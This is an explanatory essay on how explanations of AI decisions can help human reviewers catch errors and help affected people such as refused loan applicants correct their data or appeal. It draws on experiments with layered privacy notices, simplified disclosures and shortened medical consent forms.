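# Explanations of AI decisions that overseers and affected people can use

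## What should an explanation of an AI decision let its reader do?

An explanation of an AI decision is information, given with the decision, about why the system made it. Neither the decision itself ("refuse") nor the confidence score that many systems attach to it ("82% likely to default") is an explanation. The main readers of explanations are overseers, who have the authority to accept, change or stop an AI system's decisions, and affected people, whom the decisions are about.

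A woman applies to a bank for a loan, and an AI system scores her application and recommends refusal. A reviewer at the bank sees the recommendation in her file and can overturn it. If the reviewer lets it stand, the applicant gets a refusal letter. The bank may give both of them the same explanation, but they know different things. The reviewer knows the bank's lending policy and has the file, but has never met the applicant and may have forty more files to review that afternoon. The applicant knows what she earns and owes but not what the bank has recorded about her.

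The reviewer's main task is to catch a wrong output. The recommendation can be wrong even when every entry in the file is accurate. For example, the system might mark down an applicant for her short credit history when she has spent ten years abroad, paying her debts on time. To catch this mistake, the reviewer needs a reason specific enough that checking it against the file could show it to be false.

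An explanation should also let the applicant correct wrong input data, since the applicant is usually better placed to do this than a reviewer. The system may have worked exactly as its designers intended on an income figure with a digit missing. To a reviewer, that figure looks like any other, but the applicant would quickly spot the error if the letter printed it. For this purpose, a plain list of the values used is more useful than a detailed account of how the system weighed them.

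The applicant can also appeal by asking the bank, an ombudsman or a court to reverse the refusal. She needs grounds to argue on and facts unrelated to the model, such as who hears the appeal, the deadline, and what evidence counts. Challenging a past decision as wrong is called contestation. It differs from recourse, which means accepting the refusal as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time.

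### The main forms of explanation

Different forms of explanation answer different questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), built a loan-approval task using eleven facts about each applicant. They matched explanation methods to the questions a reader might ask: why this result, what would have changed it, and what happens if the figures are different. Four forms recur in the research, and for the refused loan they might read as follows.

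- Feature weights rank the inputs by how far each one pushed the result: "Missing credit history counted most against this application, followed by the size of the loan."
- Similar cases set the application beside earlier ones: "Of the five past applicants most like this one, four failed to repay."
- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision: "With a monthly income of €2,900 instead of €2,400, the system would have recommended approval."
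- A written rationale is a passage of prose from a language model: "Although the applicant has steady work, her short credit history and the large sum requested make refusal the prudent course."

None of these four explanations suits every task. Feature weights show the applicant which entries are most worth checking, if the letter also prints them. The counterfactual is good for recourse and weak for an appeal, because it shows her how to pass the bank's test but not whether the test was fair or correctly applied. With similar cases, the reviewer can open the five files and judge whether those people really resemble the applicant. The written rationale is the easiest to read and the most one-sided. For example, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o to state its prediction before explaining it, so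 the text amounted to a defence of an answer already given. A separate question is whether any of the four is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

The bank could measure whether its explanations work in four ways. It could ask readers whether they liked the explanations (satisfaction) or whether they have confidence in the system (trust). It could test whether readers understand how the system behaves and what the explanation means (comprehension). Or it could count the errors they caught, the wrong entries they corrected and the appeals they brought on good grounds (correct action). Correct action is the reason for having explanations, and it is also the hardest of the four to measure. Most research includes no human study at all. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate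 Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study.

People can be satisfied with an empty explanation, so their satisfaction doesn't show that it helps them act correctly. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this by giving 189 people an unfamiliar problem, which was to decide at what age someone should start drawing a US Social Security pension, given their expected lifespan, marital status and benefit level. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then faced ten more without help. One group of 63 saw only the best answers during practice. A second group also got an empty, or "placebic", explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got a reason they could apply to other cases: "This person has a long lifespan, so they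 should file later", with the added point that waiting raises the monthly payment.

In the test, people who had read the usable reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people given empty explanations and 2.87 for people given none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction had no significant correlation with how well a person did. The advantage of usable reasons over no explanation was significant for the bonus money participants earned but fell just short of significance for the size of their errors. The participants were also novices learning a rule, which is quite different from a loan officer checking a file. Still, the bank could not have used the satisfaction ratings in this test to tell which of the two explanations was better. In an earlier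 experiment with chess puzzles, the same team found that usable explanations led to better test results than empty ones.

Trust has a different defect, which is that it is an attitude towards the system as a whole. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from reliance, which is what a person does with a particular recommendation. Neither guarantees the other. A reviewer who doubts the system may still follow its recommendation late in the day with many files left. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may also trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them. Trust is also easy to raise. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the report of the chess experiment, cites a study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations increased perceived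 trust about as much as real ones did. A rating of overall trust doesn't show whether a person would decline to trust the system in a particular case, which is what catching an error requires.

Comprehension is closer to what readers need from an explanation, because an applicant who misreads the letter will neither correct her data nor appeal in time. It is less decisive for the reviewer, who can understand that the system relies on credit history without knowing whether it has misjudged this applicant. Researchers should test comprehension instead of asking people how well they understand, because in a study by He and colleagues, participants who felt they understood more also tended to follow the AI more when it was wrong. Researchers also cannot infer one outcome from another. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey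 of user studies found that results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

If a reviewer decides a hundred cases, the number they get right may not show whether they are doing the job they are there to do.

Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, measures overreliance as the proportion of the AI's wrong answers on which the person also ends up wrong, and underreliance as the proportion of its right answers on which the person ends up wrong. A productive override is a human decision that replaces a wrong recommendation with a right one. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports the term from a study by researchers at Harvard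 Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. The definition requires the replacement to be right because, when there are more than two options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose an AI system is right in 85 of 100 loan cases. A reviewer working without explanations catches 6 of its 15 errors and wrongly overrides 5 of its correct answers. With explanations, the same reviewer catches 2 errors and wrongly overrides 1 correct answer.

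| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer agrees | 80 | 84 |
| AI right, reviewer overrides | 5 | 1 |
| AI wrong, reviewer overrides (productive override) | 6 | 2 |
| AI wrong, reviewer agrees | 9 | 13 |
| Right final decisions | 86 | 86 |
| Share of AI errors caught | 40% | 13% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 87% |
| Underreliance | 6% | 1% |

The number of right final decisions equals the AI's right answers plus productive overrides minus wrong overrides, so both cases total 86 (85 + 6 − 5 and 85 + 2 − 1). Only the difference between the two kinds of override affects the total, so a reviewer who intervenes often and one who hardly intervenes can score the same. Here accuracy is unchanged, but the share of the AI's errors caught has dropped from 40% to 13%.

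The reviewer makes 14 wrong decisions with or without explanations, but overrides fewer correct recommendations with them. If all mistakes cost the same and the AI never changed, the bank would have no reason to prefer either column. The overrides look better with explanations, since 2 out of 3 are right, compared with 6 out of 11 without them. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance that takes the number of recommendations followed as given. In this example, explanations raise it from 0.55 to 0.67.

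A reviewer who follows the AI more often can correct fewer of its errors. By the formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues, someone who follows this AI in 89 cases out of 100 could reach 96 right decisions by overriding it only when it is wrong, while someone who follows it in 97 cases could reach 88 at most. The difference shows when the AI gets worse, for example because the bank begins lending to a kind of customer the system has rarely seen. If the AI's accuracy fell to 70 in 100 and the reviewers' habits stayed the same, the reviewer without explanations would make about 78 right decisions and the one with explanations about 73. Real habits would probably shift somewhat as the errors became obvious. But a bank employs a reviewer largely to catch such errors, and the reviewer with explanations has lost most of the ability to do so without any change in the headline figure.

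The example is invented, but experiments have found similar patterns. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) found in a small lending pilot that people followed the AI more when they were shown the predicted profit or loss of each option, especially when the AI was wrong.

Even these shares don't reliably measure the AI's influence, because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong refusal might have refused the loan anyway. Many researchers therefore record a person's own answer before revealing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. They can then measure how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, which is called relative self-reliance. This method is less realistic, because many workplaces show the recommendation from the start,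 and people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. Most participants were also lay people (in 20 of the 22 experiments), and a trained loan officer may behave differently.

### The question, and what older disclosures can add

We need to know when more information about an AI decision helps its reader catch an error, correct a record or bring an appeal, and when it makes those things less likely. People usually assume that more information is better, or at worst harmless. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has begun to look into this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among the assumptions it examines.

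Other fields have worked on the same assumption for much longer. Companies publish privacy notices so that customers can decide what to share, researchers hand out consent forms so that volunteers know what they are agreeing to, and drug labels list benefits and harms so that patients can weigh them. These are all disclosures, meaning any information an institution hands over, whether or not it explains anything. Researchers have run trials comparing longer and shorter versions, layered and plain ones, and prose and tables, and have measured what readers understood and sometimes what they chose. Few explainable-AI papers test anything on people, so these trials are useful evidence on whether readers can find the one fact they need in a document somebody else wrote.

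The comparison is limited, mainly for the overseer. A patient reading a drug label still has a choice to make, whereas the bank's reviewer already has a recommendation on the screen, with the explanation attached. Clear writing that helps the patient choose well may only make a wrong recommendation easier for the reviewer to accept. The refused applicant is in between. She has no choice to make about the loan, but she has to understand the bank's letter and decide whether to act on it, much like someone reading a consent form. We can therefore learn a good deal about what she will understand from trials of notices, forms and labels. Finding out whether a reviewer will catch the AI's mistakes requires tests with reviewers and an AI that is sometimes wrong.

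## Do layered and shortened privacy notices inform people better?

A layered privacy notice first shows the reader one screen of key points under standard headings, with a link to the full policy. The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised the format for online privacy policies. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* reports that by 2005 companies including Microsoft and IBM were using it, and European privacy regulators supported it.

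The case for layering is that hardly anyone reads the full text, so a summary should reach people who would otherwise learn nothing. It also shouldn't leave careful readers less informed, since they can still click through to the rest.

Hardly anyone reads the full text. Surveys are a poor guide, because the share of people who say they read such documents ranges from 1% to 65%. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a literature review by the Behavioural Insights Team for the UK government, cites better evidence from Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who used the browsing records of more than 90,000 US households. Only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. In the 2007 data, shoppers opened it on 63 of 131,729 visits to software sellers' websites. In an online experiment with mock websites,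 9.4% of visitors opened the terms when they didn't have to, and 19.8% did when told that reading them would take less than five minutes. Skipping such documents is reasonable, since by one estimate an American would need about 200 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encountered.

### Layered policies made readers faster and less accurate

McDonald and colleagues tested whether careful readers lose anything when they read a summary. In late 2008 they gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each and asked them to find answers in it. The policies came from Disney, Microsoft, Nextag, IBM, Walmart and O'Reilly, with every company renamed "Acme". Some participants got the company's own prose, which ran from 928 to 6,329 words. Others got a report from Privacy Finder, a search tool that turned each company's machine-readable policy into the same set of bulleted statements. A third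 group got a layered notice. Microsoft and IBM already had one, and the researchers wrote another for O'Reilly.

Each of the four scored questions had the answer options "yes", "no" and "does not say", so guessing would get 33% right. The table shows average results across the three companies whose policies came in all three formats.

| Question | Full prose | Layered | Privacy Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
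| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 78% | 94% |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 52% | 43% | 80% |
| May the company share your email address with other marketers? | 55% | 57% | 65% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 28% | 68% |

Across the whole sample, the differences between formats were significant for every question except email sharing. Layered notices did worst on the other three questions, even the one about cookies, which readers of the full prose could answer just by spotting the word. IBM's summary mentioned cookies only to tell readers they could turn them off in their browser, and 69% answered correctly.

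The summaries worked well for the information they contained. O'Reilly's summary included the instructions for leaving the mailing list, and 92% of its readers found them, compared with 93% of those who had the full text. Microsoft's summary offered only a link labelled "Web form", and 18% of its readers answered correctly.

Easier prose didn't help either. McDonald and colleagues scored each policy's readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. When asked about email sharing, 64% of people answered correctly for the company with the hardest prose and 55% for the one with the easiest. The scores ranged only from 32 to 46, and experts recommend at least 60 for the general public, so even the most readable policy was hard. This is weak evidence against plain language as such, but it suggests that small gains in readability achieve little.

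McDonald and colleagues concluded that people who didn't find an answer in the summary seldom went on to the full policy. There is less evidence for the common claim that these readers then assume that whatever the summary leaves out doesn't happen. Someone who found nothing about telemarketing might answer "no" or "does not say", and the main scoring treated both as wrong if the policy allowed telemarketing. When the researchers accepted "does not say" as correct, the formats no longer differed significantly on telemarketing, so many of those readers may have known that they hadn't found the answer. The difference on cookies remained, so some people may have taken the omission to mean "no". This distinction matters because a reader who notices that information is missing can still ask about it.

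Readers did not seem to realise that they had understood the layered policies less well. They rated these policies slightly easier to understand than the other formats, and were no less confident that they had understood them.

### Why a fixed table does better

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University next designed a privacy table modelled on food nutrition labels. Each row is a type of information, each column is a use or a recipient, and each cell shows whether the company uses or shares that information in that way. They compared the table and two shorter variants with full prose and layered notices in an online experiment with more than 750 people. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from a US research-training programme, reports that the standard formats significantly improved accuracy, speed and enjoyment.

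The table and the layered notice are both short and can both link to a longer text, so brevity can't explain the difference. A layered notice has standard headings, but the company decides what to write under them and can leave out telemarketing altogether. A table with fixed rows and columns has a cell for every practice, so readers can learn from an empty cell that the company doesn't follow that practice. The Privacy Finder results support this explanation. Only that format required companies to state whether they telemarketed, and its readers were right more than twice as often as readers of layered notices.

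Putting each kind of information in the same place in every policy also helps people who see more than one. Cranor (2012), in *Privacy Tool User Studies*, argues that readers learn where to find answers and can compare companies. Most experiments show each participant a single policy, so they don't measure this advantage.

This only works if the format is strict. Walmart and O'Reilly had identical practices on leaving the mailing list, yet 51% of people answered correctly from Walmart's Privacy Finder report and 79% from O'Reilly's. O'Reilly had used a free-text field to add a second link at the very end, where readers were more likely to see it. Even a strict format, like any summary, leaves out the practices that its designers don't give a row. A bank could use a similarly strict format when it refuses a loan, listing every input its system uses and printing "none recorded" wherever the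 file is empty. An applicant with ten years of credit history abroad would then see that the bank had no record of it.

### What if people don't read the notice at all?

McDonald and colleagues told their participants to look for answers, which few people do outside a study. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested notices on people who had reason to care about privacy but had not been told to study the text. They hired a market research firm to run a survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases.

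The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the experiment, in which each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, and another followed none of them. A control group saw a blank screen. The notice disclosed that the researchers would sell the answers and pass them to insurance companies.

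In Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment, simplifying the privacy notice had "little or no effect" on what people understood, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had. People said they were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen. *The Failure of Transparency* (Ben-Shahar, 2017), testimony to the US Congress, adds that even a short warning box modelled on a food label changed nothing. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so he and Chilton circulated their paper before collecting data to show that they hadn't fitted the design to the result.

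Ben-Shahar's explanation is that people don't read the notice, whatever its format. An experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler suggests that reading may not be enough. They showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies on facial recognition and email scanning. Participants seem to have read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when they had seen only the vague version. Strahilevitz thinks that lay people rely on what they already believe companies are allowed to do. Similarly, an applicant refused by a bank might assume the bank was entitled to refuse, however clearly its letter explains how to appeal.

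The results are better when people have a reason to read. The Behavioural Insights Team ran six online trials in 2018 with 7,953 people in the UK. It told them in advance that they would be asked questions and earn about 10p for each correct answer. The first trial, with 1,812 people in the analysis, used a mock checkout page for a T-shirt. The control page had only a link to the terms and conditions. The other versions showed the full terms in a scrolling box, four key terms with icons, or the same four terms as questions and answers.

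People who saw the control page answered 3.4 of 8 questions correctly on average. The scrolling box raised the average score by 0.9 points, the icons by 1.2, and the question-and-answer format also by 1.2, or 36% above the control. People who read the summaries scored 81% higher than the control group on the terms the summaries listed. They did no worse on the terms left out, and the question-and-answer group did 8% better on those.

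This result is compatible with the finding that summaries hide what they omit, because the two studies compared summaries with different things. In the shop trial, the alternative was a link that people could ignore, so a summary replaced little reading. McDonald and colleagues compared summaries with a full text already on the screen. The shop trial also tested a version with the full terms on the page, and its readers scored 15% above the control group on the unlisted terms, about twice the gain from the question-and-answer summary. A summary therefore informs people better than a text that nobody opens, but it can inform them less well than a text they would otherwise search.

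### Making readers slow down

Two experiments from 2026 tested ways to hold people's attention. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent received the full privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz from memory. The pass mark was 80%, which meant at least five correct answers.

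| Format | Passed at first attempt | Median reading time | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | 10 seconds | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | 8 seconds | 19% |
| Highlighted, with short explanations | 21% | 39 seconds | 41% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 70 seconds | 31% |
| Highlighted, one section at a time | 31% | 55 seconds | 24% |
| Highlighted with explanations, one section at a time | 15% | 51 seconds | 44% |

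Highlighting alone had almost no effect, although the highlighted sentences contained the answers to the quiz. The slides, which stayed on screen for at least five seconds each, had the highest pass rate. But each group had only about 50 people, and average scores did not differ significantly between formats. The only difference between two formats that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was between the slides and the last format in the table, so the slides' lead over plain text is promising but unproven. Adding explanations to a page may also make it less effective, since the pass rate in the last two rows was half as high with them as without.

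Every group took the comprehension quiz, so the experiment cannot show how much parents learn from taking one. In the three groups where parents could consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed went on to consent. In over 80% of answers from the plain-text group, parents said they had read the policy fully or understood it, but only 17% had passed. In the other three groups, parents who failed had to review the policy and retake the quiz, and could consent only if they passed. About two thirds of them improved, but only 18% to 34%, depending on the format, reached the pass mark. A quiz that blocks consent would turn away many people who want the service. A bank that required the same kind of quiz before accepting an appeal would shut out some of the applicants who most need to appeal.

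*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) presents a page that shows animated diagrams beside the policy as the reader scrolls. The study compared it with plain text, an interactive privacy table, the same table with a link to the full text, and an interactive diagram. Each of the 454 participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on OpenAI's or TikTok's policy, and could consult the policy while judging eight statements true or false.

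Accuracy ranged only from 73% to 78% across formats, compared with 50% for guessing. The table scored highest and was the only format reliably better than the scrolling page, by 2.5 percentage points. The company whose policy people read mattered far more than the format. The odds of a correct answer were nearly five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's. People found the scrolling page more engaging and less tiring than plain text, but it did not make their answers reliably more accurate.

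In this experiment, 90% of the people who had a table with a link opened the full text, unlike the readers who stopped at the summary in 2008. They were paid, had been told to consult the policy, and had spare time. People with the link were right 76% of the time, compared with 78% for people with the table alone, so there is no sign that the extra text helped.

### Effects on reading time

Layering saved time. In the study by McDonald and colleagues, people took 5.7 minutes to answer the telemarketing question from a layered notice and 8.2 minutes from full prose. For the mailing-list link, the times were 4.0 and 5.4 minutes. But people also finish sooner if they stop searching before they find the answer. Privacy Finder was about as fast as layering, at 5.5 minutes for telemarketing, and its readers were more often right, so its time saving was a real gain.

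The formats that seemed to help in the parents' experiment took longer. The slides added a minute to the median reading time but only half a minute to the total, because parents who had seen them finished the quiz faster. Méndez and Such found that no format was significantly faster than plain text. After the compulsory 90 seconds, people took about four minutes to answer the questions with the scrolling page or the text, and five and a half with the interactive diagram.

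Half a minute is a small price for understanding one important document. It would be a large one if every website charged it.

### The argument that notices pile up

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make this central to a wider attack on disclosure laws. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes such laws as the most common way of protecting personal autonomy and as a spectacular failure. In his testimony, Ben-Shahar argued that people ignore notices partly because there are so many of them. He said ignoring them is rational because mortgages, medical treatment and insurance all come with their own, and no one has time for them all. Ryan Bubb, reviewing their book in the *Michigan Law Review*, likewise lists the "rampant use" of disclosure among the factors that worsen its other problems.

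If this is right, testing notices one at a time overstates their benefit. A notice that helps in an experiment takes attention from something else, and the lawmaker who requires it never sees that loss. Shortening every notice helps only temporarily if the number of notices keeps growing. Ben-Shahar also sees a dilemma in simplification, since a short notice leaves out risks and a full one is too long to use. The results for layered notices are good evidence that short notices leave out risks.

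His conclusion that disclosure rules are "entirely ineffective" goes too far. The T-shirt trial shows that a better format can raise understanding by a third among people who have a reason to look, and a refused loan applicant has a stronger reason to look than a payment of 10p a question. None of these experiments tested whether people understand each notice less well as they receive more of them.

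Defenders of disclosure reply that a notice can be useful even if its intended readers ignore it, because regulators, journalists and advocacy groups can read it on everyone's behalf. The case is strongest for regulators because, as McDonald and colleagues explain, US privacy protection relies partly on the power of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to act against companies that break their own published policies. Lawyers use these texts too, and the Facebook and Google practices in Strahilevitz and Kugler's experiment were the subject of class actions at the time. For journalists and advocates the argument is plausible, since one person who finds an alarming clause can publicise it to millions, but it is supported more by reasoning than by measurement.

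However, the same text protects the company. A firm can point to a vague phrase about "marketing purposes" to show that its telemarketing broke no promise. Ben-Shahar notes that US courts mostly treat a posted notice as enough to make data collection lawful.

The reply also works better for general policies than for individual decisions. A privacy policy is public and the same for every customer, so one expert can read it on behalf of them all. But a refusal letter is about one applicant, and an error in her recorded income will go uncorrected unless she or someone she shows the letter to notices it.

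## Do simpler consent forms improve understanding?

The consent form for a medical study explains what the study involves, what could go wrong and how to leave. Volunteers have more reason to read it than most people have to read a privacy notice, because the study may affect their health. But the forms are long and hard to read. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that forms for late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words. The average consent form requires an eleventh-grade reading level, which American pupils reach at about 16, while 54% of US adults read below the sixth-grade level.

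An editor can simplify a consent form by cutting words, replacing difficult words with easy ones, or leaving out whole topics. Most trials did two or three of these together, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

### What readability scores measure

Researchers usually describe how hard a form is by its Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

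grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A form that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade of 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 14.2, which corresponds to the second year of university. With 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, the grade is 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 5.6, which suits a child of about eleven. An editor can lower the grade by one by cutting two or three words from the average sentence, or eight or nine syllables from every hundred words.

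The formula uses nothing else, so a two-page form and a twenty-page form can have the same grade. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the grade. Changing "You can leave the study at any time" to "You can't leave the study at any time" reverses the meaning, but the grade stays at 2.3. The formula also treats every short word as easy. A bank's letter saying "Your file is thin" would score below zero, but few applicants know that lenders call a credit file thin when it holds too little history to judge.

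A good readability score doesn't mean that a consent form includes what the reader needs. *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, a trial from 2012, warns that the readability formula doesn't directly determine how easy a document is to understand. Forms with better scores were better understood in that trial, but understanding was fairly poor even when the researchers had made every effort to use simple language. A very high grade level is therefore a good warning sign, but a low one is weak evidence that people will understand the form.

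### A form 69% shorter, with no loss or gain

The largest trial of a shorter consent form took place inside START, a real international study that compared immediate and delayed drug treatment for people with HIV. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 77 START clinics to a standard form of 5,927 words and another 77 to a concise form of 1,821. They assigned whole clinics so that no staff member would use both forms. After signing, 4,229 people completed a survey.

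The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early and who waited. The correct answer was a random method, like flipping a coin, and the wrong answers included the participant's preference and the researchers' view of what was best for that person. Volunteers often get this wrong, and someone who thinks a doctor picked the treatment to suit them has misunderstood what they agreed to. In clinics using the standard form, 82.0% of participants answered correctly, and in clinics using the concise form, 80.2% did. The median score on all 16 questions about the study was 13 in both groups.

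Grady and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the concise form was not much worse than the standard one. They defined "much worse" in advance as a margin of 7.5 percentage points. Allowing for variation between clinics, they estimated a difference of 0.75 points in favour of the concise form. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better. The worst end of that range was well inside the margin, so the concise form met the test for non-inferiority.

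This is much more informative than a small trial that simply fails to find a difference. Removing about 4,100 words probably didn't confuse more than about four extra people in every hundred or help more than about five.

However, a simpler form would also pass a non-inferiority test if both forms were equally poor. About one in five people in START joined without understanding that chance would decide their treatment. The margin is also a judgement, and a large enough trial could pass a form that left seven more people in a hundred confused. Nor can the design show that people learned from the form. In nearly half the clinics, staff typically spent an hour or more explaining the study. If people learned mostly from those conversations, almost any form would have passed.

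Fewer readers said the concise form was too long (10.7%, compared with 19.2% for the standard form). Satisfaction did not indicate understanding. In both groups, 98.9% were satisfied with how they had learned about the study, so nearly everyone who misunderstood randomisation must have been satisfied too.

### Three lengths compared

Emanuel and colleagues tested how well people understood consent forms without help from staff. They started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention study. They rewrote it as a 14-page form with everyday words, short sentences, tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. They also wrote a three-page form with the same kinds of improvement, based on a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted in 2024. In the trial, published in *Clinical Trials*, 334 US adults each read one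 of the three forms online and answered 14 questions from memory.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Right about randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Called the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
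| Wanted more on study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form scored significantly higher on average than readers of the long or short form. Scores for the long and short forms did not differ significantly, but with just over 100 readers per form, the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. Readers of all three forms felt well informed, even though those given the long form got a third of the answers wrong.

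The medium form was 44% shorter than the long one, its reading grade was almost five grades lower, and it had tables and timelines. Any of these changes could have produced the gain of nearly 14 points, so it is hard to say why the medium form did better.

The comparison between the medium and short forms is cleaner. Their reading grades are less than one apart and both have tables and timelines, so they differ mainly in how much they contain. Readers of the short form did almost as well on randomisation and were significantly behind on only three of the 14 questions. We would expect this if the short form explained its contents well but left out or skimmed over some of what the test covered, as layered privacy notices did. The request for more on procedures also fits this explanation. Another possible factor is reading time. Emanuel and colleagues put a timer on every page to encourage people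 to read it, so the medium form may have held their attention for longer.

The best length for a consent form depends on how many facts the reader needs, so the trial doesn't show that 14 pages is best. If all the questions had been about randomisation, readers of the medium and short forms would have scored almost the same. With more questions on procedures, readers of the short form might have scored even lower than readers of the medium form.

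The participants were also only imagining being patients. They had no decision to make, nobody to ask and no way to turn back a page. A real patient might read more closely, or might be too ill or too hopeful to take in the risks. Emanuel and colleagues also acknowledge that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, although it did them no harm. That is a serious limitation for a form rewritten at a sixth-grade level, since less educated readers are the most likely to need one.

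### Cutting words is different from simplifying them

Another trial from 2026 cut a form almost in half without making its language much easier. Lord, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms*, asked parents at a Montreal children's hospital to read a consent form for an invented study of a diabetes pill. They reduced the English form from 8,110 words to 4,459 and added diagrams, bullet points and bold type. But 1,421 of the remaining words were legal clauses that Quebec requires and the researchers could not edit. Both versions scored at about a grade 11 to 12 reading level on a different formula, which uses sentence length and the share of long words.

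Parents had 24 hours to read the form, and the researchers answered no questions about it. Among the 135 parents who read the whole form, 55.7% of those given the simplified version reached the 75% pass mark, compared with 46.2% of those given the standard one. The difference was not significant.

Lord and colleagues conclude that simplified forms neither improve nor impair parents' understanding. The average scores are stronger evidence for this than the pass rates. The two groups averaged 17.9 and 17.8 out of 25, and the plausible difference was little more than one point either way. The pass rates alone can't support the conclusion, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. A standard calculation from the two rates puts the effect of simplified forms between about 7 percentage points worse and 26 better. In both groups, more than half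 the parents got questions wrong about basic matters such as the side effects and the purpose of the study.

The main trials can be compared by what they changed:

| Comparison | Words cut | Reading grade | Staff explained the study | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, concise against standard | 69% | 10.3 to 9.2 | Yes | No difference |
| Lord and colleagues, simplified against standard | 45% | About 11–12 for both | No | No clear difference |
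| Emanuel and colleagues, medium against long | 44% | 10.7 to 6.0 | No | 13.6 points higher |
| Emanuel and colleagues, short against medium | 65% | 6.0 to 5.3 | No | 10 points lower |

Understanding clearly improved only where the reading grade fell sharply. Two of these comparisons cut about the same share of words, but only the one with much easier language improved understanding. Some older trials fit this pattern. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, a 2011 review, describes one in which people remembered more from a shortened form at grade 8.7 than from a standard form at grade 12. In another, people understood a sixth-grade form better than one at grade 16.

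Four comparisons are not enough to prove the point, since the trials also differed in their readers, diseases and questions. START had less room for improvement, because 82% of people with the standard form already understood randomisation, compared with 57% of those who read Emanuel and colleagues' long form. The presence of staff probably also matters. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed trials of 54 ways to improve consent and found that longer discussions were among the most effective. A good conversation may make up for a form's flaws, so trials that include one will tend to show less difference between forms.

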